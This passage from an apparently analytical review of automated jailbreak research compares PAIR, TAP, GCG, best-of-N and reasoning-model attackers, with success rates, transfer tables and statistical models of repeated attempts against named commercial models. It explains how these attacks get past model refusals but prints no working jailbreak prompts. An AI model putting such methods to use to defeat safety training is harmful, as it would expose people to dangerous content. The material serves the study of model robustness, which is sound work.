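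The PAIR and TAP papers also use the name "GPT-4" for different versions of the model. The "GPT-4" in the 100-request test is the version that Chao and colleagues call GPT-4 Turbo when they try it as a judge elsewhere in their paper. PAIR's 48% should therefore be compared with the 44% for GPT-4 Turbo in TAP's test, not the 60% for the older GPT-4.

TAP was more successful than PAIR on every target and usually used fewer queries. On GPT-4, TAP averaged 28.8 queries per request and PAIR averaged 39.6. (The paper's text gives 37.7 for PAIR, but its table lists that figure for GPT-3.5.) TAP needed far more queries on Claude 3 Opus, averaging 116. Query counts are not comparable across the two papers because Chao and colleagues averaged over successful searches only, while Mehrotra and colleagues included failures.

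TAP's lead over PAIR shrinks when people judge the replies instead of GPT-4. Mehrotra and colleagues labeled the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced them. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP's success rate fell from 84% to 76% and PAIR's rose from 44% to 58%, which cut the gap from 40 points to 18. They estimated that the GPT-4 judge had a false-positive rate of 13% and missed no jailbreaks. PAIR's higher rate under human labels is hard to reconcile with the estimate that the judge missed none.

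PAIR and TAP can also adapt to a filter that is in place during the search. When Mehrotra and colleagues used Llama Guard to replace GPT-4's unsafe replies with refusals, TAP still succeeded on 84% of requests and PAIR on 39%.

### Refinement or repeated sampling

Chao and colleagues' tests suggest that much of PAIR's success comes from sampling many different ideas, even though the method is named for refining prompts in response to refusals. Many short streams worked better than a few long ones, and jailbreaks were most likely to appear on the first or second query of a stream. Additional rounds helped less and less, and beyond about 50 rounds the success rate fell because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself.

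Repeated sampling can produce high success rates without any learning. If each new prompt had an independent 3% chance of working, at least one of 30 prompts would work on about 60% of requests, and at least one of 90 would work on about 94%.

The early successes are weaker evidence than they appear, because a search stops as soon as it succeeds. Easy requests succeed on the first query, so later rounds include only the harder ones. Researchers could directly test whether seeing the target's replies helps the attacker model by comparing success rates with the replies shown and hidden, after the same number of queries.

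Two other experiments come close to this. Chao and colleagues removed the written assessment that precedes each new prompt, and the success rate on Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%. But apparently the same unmodified setup scored 88% in their main test, so the drop may be due to chance. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, ran PAIR with the same two attacker models and varied the judge that gave them feedback. Better judges picked out the strongest of the 25 prompts from each search more reliably. The chance that at least one of the 25 worked hardly changed, so better feedback did not seem to help the attacker models write better prompts.

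A poor judge can still ruin a search if it controls when the search stops. TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4% when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as the judge, because GPT-3.5 wrongly rated failed attempts as successful, which ended the search early. Panfilov and colleagues avoided this problem by checking every reply afterward with a separate judge.

TAP's results are the best evidence that these searches do more than sample prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and tested each version on GPT-4 Turbo.

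| Version | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without off-topic pruning | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

They ran the version without branching 40 times per request and counted a success if any run worked. The 40 runs together averaged only 33.1 queries per request. Even if the failed requests had used all the queries, their runs would have averaged fewer than two prompts each to the target. Most runs were therefore very short, probably because the evaluator had removed their only candidate as off topic. This version is thus close to a test of repeated sampling from the same starting point. Its 48% success rate was similar to PAIR's 44% on the same model, and full TAP did much better with fewer queries.

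TAP's advantage probably came from choosing its queries better, not from long refinement. It discards useless prompts before sending them and writes several variations on the most promising ones. Its first two rounds can send at most 20 prompts, so an average of 22.5 means that most searches ended within a few rounds. Better-chosen queries make little difference on an easy target such as Vicuna, where PAIR already succeeds almost every time.

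### How the attacker model's ability changes the result

This kind of search misses any jailbreak that its attacker model cannot write or refuses to write. When Chao and colleagues tried three attacker models against Vicuna, Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna itself on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%, although GPT-3.5 was thought to be the largest. They suggested that safety training made GPT-3.5 a less useful attacker, and that getting it to format its answers correctly was harder.

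Panfilov and colleagues separated ability from willingness by fine-tuning 22 open models until they no longer refused to help. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, covering 29 targets, using PAIR, TAP and two other attacks in which a language model writes the prompts. They used 50 harmful requests and counted the attack on a request as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

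More capable models were better attackers, and average success rose almost in a straight line with the MMLU-Pro score. The paper gives the rank correlation as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another. More capable targets were harder to break, and success fell quickly once a target's score exceeded the attacker's. Panfilov and colleagues describe this with a curve based on the difference between the two scores. They first convert each score p, written as a fraction, to logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. For the median target, the fitted curve is

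logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79.

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 0.62. By this formula, it would succeed on about 68% of requests against a target that scored 0.40, 31% against one with the same score as the attacker, and 9% against one that scored 0.80. The curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family of open models also closely matched the results on the study's commercial reasoning models, all of which scored higher than every attacker.

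Panfilov and colleagues used the same formula to forecast that human testers will become less effective as models improve. They assumed a human score of 0.898. The forecast depends on a multiple-choice test being a good stand-in for skill at persuasion. They also acknowledge that people can reuse a trick from one request on the next, which these attacks don't do. Attackers' success correlated most strongly with the social-science parts of the test, such as psychology, but capable models score well on every part, so this is only weak evidence that persuasion is what matters.

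The three sizes of Llama 2 and the smallest Llama 3 did not fit the curve, because they resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training, noting that Llama 2 also refuses some harmless requests. Later Llama models fit the curve. A target's resistance to these attacks therefore depends on its training as well as its capability.

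Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, tested four newer attackers against nine targets. The attackers were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Each attacker held a conversation of up to ten turns with the target, which could draw on everything said so far, whereas in PAIR the target receives each prompt without any history. The study used 70 harmful requests, and three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5. A reply counted as a jailbreak only if it received the maximum score, reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

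Hagendorff and colleagues report a headline success rate of 97.14%, which they repeated in the peer-reviewed version published in February 2026. This rate counts a request as a success if it received the maximum score at least once across 36 pairs of attacker and target, each of which had up to ten turns. 68 of the 70 requests did. In any one subject area, about 2% to 8% of the targets' replies received the maximum score.

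The rates for individual models are more informative.

| Attacker, against any of nine targets | Requests broken | Target, under any of four attackers | Requests broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | GPT-4o | 61% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | o4-mini | 34% |
| | | Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| | | Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

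When Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests to the targets directly, no target received the maximum score on more than about 4% of them, so the conversations clearly made a difference. It is less certain that reasoning helped, because all four attackers were reasoning models and there was no non-reasoning model to compare them with. Qwen3 235B was a poor attacker even though it is a large reasoning model. It often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

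Hagendorff and colleagues describe an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models is better at undermining the safety training of other models. Panfilov and colleagues expect an attacker to become less effective as its targets improve. These claims are compatible, because a new model can be better at jailbreaking the older models still in use while being harder to jailbreak itself. Claude 4 Sonnet's results show that a target can resist attackers from the same period, at least for ten turns.

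### Do readable prompts transfer better?

All the success rates above come from a separate search against each target model. Chao and colleagues also tested whether prompts that had succeeded on one model transferred to others. The table gives the percentage that worked on each.

| Prompts made with | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
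| PAIR on GPT-4 | 71 | 2 | 65 | – | 2 | 0 | 44 |
| PAIR on Vicuna | – | 1 | 52 | 27 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| GCG on Vicuna | – | 0 | 57 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

PAIR prompts that had broken either GPT-4 or Vicuna worked on the other model far more often than a typical PAIR prompt did. When PAIR succeeded against Vicuna directly, it needed 10 queries on average, so a typical prompt had roughly a 10% chance of working. Prompts that had broken GPT-4 broke Vicuna 71% of the time. PAIR needed about 24 queries per success on GPT-4, which suggests a chance of about 4% per prompt, but 27% of the prompts that had broken Vicuna also worked on GPT-4.

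Some of this overlap arises because choosing prompts that worked on GPT-4 also removes off-topic prompts, which can't break any model. If 60% of prompts were off topic, removing them would raise a 10% success rate to 25%, still well below 71%. Part of the rest probably arises because the 48 requests on which PAIR broke GPT-4 are likely to be easier than average for Vicuna too.

Chao and colleagues attribute PAIR's advantage over GCG to its readable prompts, which target weaknesses that models share. The GPT-4 and Gemini results support the idea that readable prompts transfer better. But the GCG suffixes did slightly better than PAIR on GPT-3.5, so unreadable prompts can transfer too. Hardly any PAIR prompts worked on Llama 2 or the Claude models, so readability doesn't guarantee transfer.

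PAIR and GCG prompts also differ in how closely they are fitted to one model. PAIR stops at the first prompt that works, after about ten tries on Vicuna, while GCG runs for 500 steps to lower the loss on that same model. Zou and colleagues saw transfer decline in the later steps of a GCG run, so GCG's low transfer rates may be partly due to overfitting. A fairer comparison would stop the GCG search as soon as a suffix worked, or train an attacker model to write readable prompts against Vicuna alone for a similar number of steps.

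A perplexity filter could also explain GCG's low success rate on GPT-4. Such filters block text to which a language model assigns very low probability, which includes most meaningless strings. When Chao and colleagues put one in front of Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 56% to 3%, while PAIR's fell only from 88% to 81%. However, GCG's 57% success rate on GPT-3.5 suggests that OpenAI was not blocking such strings on all its models.

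Mehrotra and colleagues ran a larger transfer test, again starting from prompts that had jailbroken one model. The "Prompts" column shows how many prompts they used, and the other columns show the percentage that also worked on each new target.

| Prompts made with | Prompts | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | PaLM-2 | Gemini Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
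| TAP on GPT-4 Turbo | 42 | 79 | 0 | 48 | 57 | – | 81 | 24 | 74 | 14 |
| TAP on GPT-4 | 45 | 64 | 0 | 56 | – | 64 | 69 | 27 | 62 | 11 |
| TAP on Vicuna | 49 | – | 0 | 22 | 14 | 33 | 41 | 24 | 55 | 8 |
| PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo | 22 | 68 | 0 | 55 | 82 | – | 82 | 14 | 55 | 32 |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 30 | 77 | 0 | 63 | – | 63 | 63 | 30 | 50 | 23 |
| PAIR on Vicuna | 47 | – | 0 | 17 | 17 | 23 | 21 | 15 | 34 | 4 |
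| GCG on Vicuna | 50 | – | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Mehrotra and colleagues had the GPT-4 judge rate each result ten times and counted it as a success if the judge rated it a success at least once, which probably raised all the rates somewhat. Even so, GCG's transfer rate to GPT-3.5 was only 8%, compared with 57% in Chao and colleagues' test. They suspected that OpenAI's updates had weakened the suffixes, but the two tests also used different requests, judges and versions of GPT-3.5, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

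In both tests, prompts made on GPT-4 transferred to Vicuna much more often than prompts made on Vicuna transferred to GPT-4. Ball and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with suffixes. A prompt that gets past a more resistant model often works on a weaker one, while many of the prompts that work on Vicuna would fail on almost any other model.

Transfer rates can mislead because their denominators differ between methods. Of the prompts made on GPT-4 Turbo, 7 of PAIR's 22 (32%) worked on Claude 3 Opus, compared with 6 of TAP's 42 (14%). Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that PAIR's rate may be higher because the method breaks only the requests that are easy on any model. TAP's larger set probably includes prompts for harder requests, which lower its percentage without making TAP less useful to an attacker.

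### When the method transfers and the prompts do not

TAP broke Google's PaLM-2 and Gemini Pro about equally easily, succeeding on 98% of requests for PaLM-2 and 96% for Gemini, with 16 and 12 queries on average. But prompts made on other models worked more often on Gemini. Of the TAP prompts that broke GPT-4 Turbo, 74% also worked on Gemini and only 24% on PaLM-2. TAP prompts made on GPT-4 and Vicuna showed the same pattern, and so did PAIR's prompts. The two models therefore seem to differ in more than their general resistance to jailbreaks.

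PaLM-2 probably had plenty of weaknesses that TAP could find, but shared fewer of them with the OpenAI models than Gemini did. A filter in front of PaLM-2 can't easily explain the gap, because the direct search would have had to get past it too. PaLM-2 still shared some weaknesses with the other models, since the transferred prompts worked on it four times as often as a typical prompt from the direct search. TAP needed about 16 queries per request on PaLM-2, so each of those prompts had about a 6% chance of success.

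A fresh TAP search broke Claude 3 Opus on 60% of requests, while at most 14% of TAP's prompts from other models worked on it. Some of that gap exists because a fresh search can try more than a hundred prompts, while a transferred prompt gets one attempt. The comparison with PaLM-2 and Gemini avoids this problem because the two needed similar numbers of queries.

The attacker model also limits what these searches can show about shared weaknesses. On Vicuna, role-playing accounted for 82 of PAIR's 88 successes, and Hagendorff and colleagues found that the attacker models mostly used strategies listed in their instructions. An attacker model that tries the same few ideas on every target will mostly find jailbreaks based on those ideas, and it can miss other weaknesses. PAIR and TAP almost never broke Llama 2, for example, but GCG succeeded on 54% of the same 50 requests.

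Panfilov and colleagues note that attacker models trained to break a particular model often do poorly against newer ones. An adaptive search that succeeds on ten models shows that each has a weakness the attacker model can find, but not that they share any. To count the shared weaknesses, researchers would need to test every candidate prompt on all ten models, including the prompts that failed on the model they were written for.

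## Experiments with many random variations of one prompt

Best-of-N makes random changes to a single request, rather than using an attacker model to write new prompts as PAIR and TAP do. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used this procedure in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* to break leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on at least half of the requests they tried.

### How best-of-N works

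A program makes a random change, called an augmentation, to the surface of the original request, sends the changed request to the target, and passes the reply to a judge. If the judge finds the reply harmless, the program applies a new random change to the original request. It stops at the first success or after N attempts. The method needs no gradient or surrogate. Later attempts don't depend on earlier failures, so an attacker could run all of them at once.

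For text, the changes scramble letters inside words, change capitalization and swap some characters for others, while leaving the request readable to a person. For images, the request appears as writing in a picture, with varying font, size, color, position and background. For audio, the program changes the speed, pitch and volume of a spoken request and adds background sounds.

Hughes and colleagues tested 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with up to 10,000 attempts per request for text and 7,200 for images and audio. They used GPT-4o to judge the replies, then read every reply it flagged and threw out the false positives. This may have made the reported success rates slightly too low, because a false positive ended the search for that request, which then counted as a failure even though more attempts might have succeeded. However, a reply counted as a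 success if it contained any relevant harmful information, even if incomplete.

### Success rates by model and medium

The table gives the percentage of requests broken after a given number of attempts.

| Target | Text, 100 | Text, 1,000 | Text, 10,000 | Images, 7,200 | Audio, 7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 85 | 95 | 67 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66 | 85 | 92 | 88 | – |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 74 | 89 | 56 | 71 |
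| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 63 | 78 | 33 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18 | 42 | 64 | 46 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 | 30 | 50 | 25 | 59 |

The models tested all date from 2024. Given each request once, in its original wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. The success rate rises with the number of attempts, approximately following a power law.

How models rank by ease of jailbreaking depends on the medium. Claude 3 Opus was almost as easy to break with images as with text, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much harder to break with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro broke more often with audio than with text. As in Luo and Han's tests, the changing ranking suggests that some models have weaknesses that others lack.

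The method also had mixed success against two defended models. Circuit breaking is a form of training meant to disrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. Best-of-N broke a Llama model with this training on 52% of requests, compared with 94% for an ordinary Llama model of the same size. It broke Cygnet, a commercial system that combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defenses, on only 5%. That rate rose to 67% after the researchers rewrote the standing instructions that come before each request, though a figure caption in the paper gives 86%.

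Other tests suggest that the method also works on later models. In the comments on *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the LessWrong post that announced the paper, one of the researchers reported that 3,000 attempts broke o1-mini, an early reasoning model, on 69.2% of requests, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o mini. The NeurIPS version of the paper (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) adds o1 to the models that the method broke. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) independently tested random changes on 17 models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2, and found that 25 variations per request were enough to significantly improve an attacker's chances.

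The closest replication on a 2025 model is *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested the text version on GPT-4.1 mini with 1,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. The success rate was 92.6% according to one automatic judge and 88.6% according to another. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same judges gave 97.6% and 88.0%. The original study reported 85% for GPT-4o mini after 1,000 attempts, but that figure excludes false positives removed by hand, so GPT-4.1 mini is not necessarily more vulnerable to the attack. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also used best-of-N, with a wider set of changes, on GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of these tests used a leading 2026 model.

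### Changed prompts and lucky replies

Models normally choose their words partly at random, so someone who sends the same prompt many times gets many different replies, and one of them may be harmful. To find out how much the augmentations add, Hughes and colleagues sent each unchanged request 500 times and compared the result with 500 varied attempts. On text, varied attempts broke about 23% of requests on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 57% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66% on GPT-4o. These were 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times the rates for unchanged requests, which implies that plain repetition broke roughly 7%, 3% and 19%. (The paper's text appears to swap the results for Claude and GPT-4o. The percentages here follow its detailed table, and the multiples assume that they were swapped too.)

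Augmentations also helped with images and audio. Sending Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same plain image of the request 500 times never produced a jailbreak. With audio, varied attempts succeeded three times as often as repeated ones on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as often on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A second test separates the two sources of chance more cleanly by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0. At that setting, a model almost always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Repeating an unchanged text request barely raised the success rate on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Varied requests still worked, and their success rate after 10,000 attempts was only 0.7 percentage points lower than at the normal temperature on Claude 3 Opus. The largest drop was 27.7 points, on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

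At temperature 0, nearly all the variation in responses comes from the prompt, so a change of spelling that hardly affects what a person would understand can be enough to turn a refusal into compliance. This happened with models from three companies. The models therefore share a weakness, but it is a very general one, and different misspellings might exploit it in each model.

### How often a winning prompt works again

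Hughes and colleagues sent each successful prompt to the same model another 100 times. The table gives the average percentage of these repeats that produced a harmful reply.

| Target | Text, temperature 1 | Text, temperature 0 | Images, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0 | 51.7 | 27.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7 | 50.3 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4 | 28.7 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 24.3 | 27.6 | 16.4 |
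| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5 | 23.4 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9 | 15.0 | 29.3 |
| Average of the six | 28.6 | 32.8 | 24.6 |

The paper's caption gives the text averages as 32% and 47%, which do not match the rows. Its main text rounds the temperature-1 averages to 30% for text and 25% for images. Audio prompts were even less reliable. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, audio prompts that had succeeded once worked again 15% of the time on average, but the median was about 2%, so half of them almost never worked again.

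A search that stops at its first success will often stop on a lucky reply to a prompt that usually fails. But luck only partly explains the successes against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some misspellings must be better than others at breaking it. Nearly half of the requests that it eventually answered needed more than 100 attempts, so a typical variation of one of those requests had a chance of around 1% or less. Yet the winning prompts worked 46% of the time on average. If they were no better than typical variations, those for the easier requests would have to work about 86% of the time to produce that average, and a single attempt would break more than 35% of all requests. In fact, even 50 attempts broke only 34%.

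The temperature-0 results support this. At that setting, a prompt tended to work either nearly every time or hardly ever, as we would expect if some winning prompts reliably break the model and others had succeeded by chance.

Some of the apparent unreliability may also come from the judge. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and another attack on five open models, and had Llama Guard models rate each result ten times. When they counted only results that all ten ratings called harmful, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so it came entirely from the judge's inconsistent verdicts. The test set had only ten prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Inconsistent verdicts could have lowered the repeat rates in the table somewhat, but a judge would have to miss most of the harmful replies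 to explain rates as low as 15%.

### Whether the winning prompts carry over

The low reliability of winning prompts limits how much transfer anyone could observe. If someone sent each winning text prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro once to an exact copy of that model, only about 15% would work, even though the two models share every weakness. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an exact copy, 46% would work. A transfer rate of 15% could therefore mean that a new model shares all the weaknesses the prompts exploit if they were found on Gemini, but only some of them if they were found on Claude. A useful test would send each prompt many times to both the original model and the new one.

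Hughes and colleagues do not report trying winning text prompts on other models. They tested whether audio changes that work on one request also work on others on the same model. They drew 480 random combinations of speed, pitch and the other audio changes and applied each one to all the requests. No combination worked on more than 4% of the requests on either Gemini 1.5 Flash or Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also built combinations from the single changes that had looked most promising, and the best of these worked on 5% of requests on Flash and 8% on Pro. An evolutionary search for a combination that would work on many requests also failed.

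Successful recordings were fragile as well. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, they worked again 14.6% of the time when the researchers sent exactly the same file. The rate fell to 9.7% when they applied the same changes to the original recording again, which produces a file that sounds identical but differs slightly in its digital values. Adding "please" and "thanks" to the request lowered the rate to 2.5%, and speeding up the speech by 10% cut it about tenfold. The researchers found no link between a request's subject and the changes that worked on it. Statistical models trained to predict which recordings would succeed did only modestly better than chance.

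If an inaudible difference cuts a recording's success rate by a third on one model, the same recording will probably not work well on a model with different weights. This evidence is indirect and comes from audio attacks on a single target model, but it suggests that most of the individual strings and recordings best-of-N finds are specific to the model they broke.

In the same study, readable text exploited a weakness that held across many requests and partly across two models, which no combination of random audio changes did. The researchers adapted PAIR to write opening passages that could go in front of many requests, and collected 164 of them by searching against Gemini 1.5 Flash. When spoken aloud, the most effective passage jailbroke Flash on 77% of requests, and the highest rate for any passage on Gemini 1.5 Pro was 34%. Passages that worked better on Flash also tended to work better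 on Pro (correlation 0.50). Both models come from Google, so the results may be weak evidence of transfer between companies' models.

The two kinds of attack can also work better together. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a long opening of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests succeeded on only 6.3% of requests by itself. With random variations added, it took 218 attempts to reach the success rate that best-of-N alone reached after 6,000.

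Best-of-N works as a method across models, but there is little sign that the prompts it finds transfer between them. The same procedure broke every undefended model in the study, yet a successful prompt often failed when sent again to the same model. These results support the idea that models share a sensitivity to variation, but not that they share a set of successful strings. This sensitivity may be slight for many requests, because 10,000 attempts can reveal a very small chance of failure. If a model complied with three in every 10,000 variations of a request, 10,000 attempts would break it on that request about 95% of the time.

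### Agreement about which requests are hard

Requests that were hard to break on one model tended to be hard to break on others. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests for each model by the number of attempts until the first success, with unbroken requests tied for last place. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8 for most pairs of models.

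That is close to the highest value the measurement could give, because the number of attempts depends heavily on luck. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and about the same chance of still not having succeeded after 230. When the researchers repeated the search on GPT-4o mini with different random changes, the rankings from its own runs had correlations of only 0.78 and 0.86. Rankings from different models were therefore almost as similar as rankings from repeated runs on one model. The number of attempts each request needed was less consistent across models and could differ by orders of magnitude.

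This agreement could come from the requests rather than from weaknesses the models share. Some requests may be as mild as the earlier question about dating apps. Because partial information counted as a success, a jailbreak also succeeds more easily on a request that a few general facts can satisfy than on one that calls for a precise procedure. Scrambled spelling may make technical requests harder for every model to read. Developers also largely agree about which subjects are most dangerous and probably train their models hardest on those. Any of these would produce similar rankings even on models whose jailbreaks had nothing in common.

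The ranking of requests for the model with circuit breaking had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the rankings for the other models, although the requests and the judge were the same. If difficulty depended only on the requests, changing how a model learned to refuse should not have changed the order so much. Ties may have contributed, since about half of the requests never broke this model and shared last place. But about half never broke Gemini 1.5 Pro either, and the paper names only the circuit-breaking model as an exception. Some of the agreement among the other models therefore probably comes from similar safety training.

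The audio experiments came close to a better test by applying the same 480 combinations of changes to every request on both Gemini models. For requests recorded by people, the share of combinations that succeeded on each request had a correlation of 0.58 between the two models, and the correlation was higher for synthetic voices. These shares depend on both the request's difficulty and the models' weaknesses. Comparing different versions of a single request would remove the effect of difficulty. If the versions that broke Flash also broke Pro more often than the other versions did, the two models would share weaknesses to particular changes. The paper reports only the overall share for each request, which cannot show whether the same versions succeeded on both models.

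## Statistical models of repeated attempts

On nearly every model that Hughes and colleagues tested, best-of-N's success rate rose with the number of attempts along an approximate power law. Simple arithmetic produces the same curve whenever some requests are much harder to break than others, whatever makes them hard, so the similarity of the curves doesn't by itself show that the models share a weakness.

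### From one request to many

Suppose that every attempt at a request has the same chance p of producing a jailbreak, and that the attempts are independent. Best-of-N roughly meets these conditions, while PAIR and TAP, which build on earlier attempts, don't. The chance that all N attempts at the request fail is

(1 − p)^N,

which falls exponentially as N grows. A test set contains many requests with different values of p, so the expected share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is

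U(N) = average over all requests of (1 − p)^N,

and the success rate is 1 − U(N).

The table compares two invented sets of requests, both with an average p of 5%. In the first set, every request has a p of exactly 5%. In the second, p follows a Beta distribution with parameters α = 0.5 and β = 9.5. A Beta distribution covers numbers between 0 and 1 and has a mean of α / (α + β). About a third of the requests in the second set have a p below 1%.

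| Attempts | Unbroken if every p is 5% | Unbroken if p varies as Beta(0.5, 9.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 69% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 29% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 9.6% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 3.0% |

A single attempt per request doesn't distinguish the two sets, but after 100 attempts the varied set has almost 50 times as many unbroken requests, because its easy requests break early and its hard ones remain. If p follows a Beta distribution, its average among the requests that have survived N attempts is α / (α + β + N). In this example the average falls from 5% at the start to about 0.45% after 100 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000.

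The survivors are mostly requests with a p below about 1/N, since a request with a much higher p has probably broken by then. In the varied set, 33% of requests have a p below 1 in 100, close to the 29% that survive 100 attempts. Similarly, 3.4% have a p below 1 in 10,000, and 3.0% survive 10,000 attempts. The shape of the curve at large N therefore depends on how many requests have a p very close to zero. Here, the share of requests with a p below some small value x is proportional to √x, so ten times as many attempts divide the unbroken share by about √10, or 3.2. For large N,

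U(N) ≈ 3.04 × N^(−0.5),

which is a power law with an exponent of 0.5. Other Beta distributions also give a power law, with α as the exponent.

### What a common curve implies

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proved a more general version of this result. Under mild conditions, the unbroken share follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). Under these conditions, any distribution with this shape near zero produces the power law, not only a Beta.

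They tested the explanation on the best-of-N data, which some of them had helped to collect. The failure rate on each request fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average over requests followed a power law on most models. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where the share of requests that had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law. Every request succeeded on that model within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the decline.

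The same pattern appears in tasks that don't involve refusal. Schaeffer and colleagues also analyzed data from Brown and colleagues, who had given Pythia models many attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. The average success rate followed a power law because a few problems were extremely hard for the models. A power law in jailbreaking is therefore not evidence of a particular flaw in safety training.

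It also doesn't show which requests or prompts break a model. U(N) depends only on how the values of p are distributed, so two models could produce identical curves while breaking on different requests, or on different variations of the same request. Hughes and colleagues' evidence that largely the same requests are hard across models came from comparing individual requests.

The curve is much steeper for some models than for others. Feng and colleagues fitted Beta distributions to three attacks on two models. The attacks were random text changes; ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes; and Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model trained to write jailbreak prompts. The table gives the fitted α under two automatic judges, first the HarmBench classifier and then GPT-4.1 mini. A larger α means additional attempts break the remaining requests faster.

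| Attack | α on GPT-4.1 mini | α on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text changes | 0.37 / 0.31 | 0.81 / 0.54 |
| ADV-LLM | 0.16 / 0.15 | 1.44 / 1.01 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.99 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.51 |

Making ten times as many attempts leaves about 43% of the surviving requests unbroken when α is 0.37, and about 15% when α is 0.81. Llama 3.1 8B has the steeper curve under the first two attacks and GPT-4.1 mini under the third, so α describes a combination of model, attack, judge and set of requests, rather than a fixed level of resistance in the model. ADV-LLM's α on Llama is probably high partly because ADV-LLM was trained on a closely related Llama model.

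The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of these twelve cases. In the other three, an unusually large number of requests had success rates near 0% or 100%, which suggests two distinct groups of requests instead of a smooth spread.

### When success rises exponentially

A power law requires some requests with a p arbitrarily close to zero. If even the safest request has some minimum chance m of breaking on each attempt, the unbroken share can't exceed (1 − m)^N, and it must eventually fall exponentially. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, combined both kinds of behavior in one formula:

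U(N) ≈ C × (1 − m)^N × N^(−ν).

Here C is a constant and ν depends on how many requests lie near the minimum. When m is zero, only the power law remains.

They found that a strong attack can produce such a minimum. Most plain harmful requests sent to Llama 3.2 3B had a close to zero chance of a jailbreak. With a GCG suffix added, even the safest requests had roughly a 10% chance. A minimum of 10% would leave at most about 0.5% of requests unbroken after 50 attempts. On a stronger GPT model, which the paper names inconsistently, the curve stayed close to a power law under attack. The general trend held for open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and for a second attack, AutoDAN.

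Halder and colleagues explain the change with a model from the physics of spin glasses (disordered magnets). In this model, the attack prompt acts like a magnetic field that pulls the output toward unsafe text. A weak field gives a power law, and a strong one gives exponential growth. This is one possible explanation of the two patterns, but the formula above needs only the assumption about the safest requests. Their experiments also differ from best-of-N because the researchers sampled many replies to prepared attack prompts.

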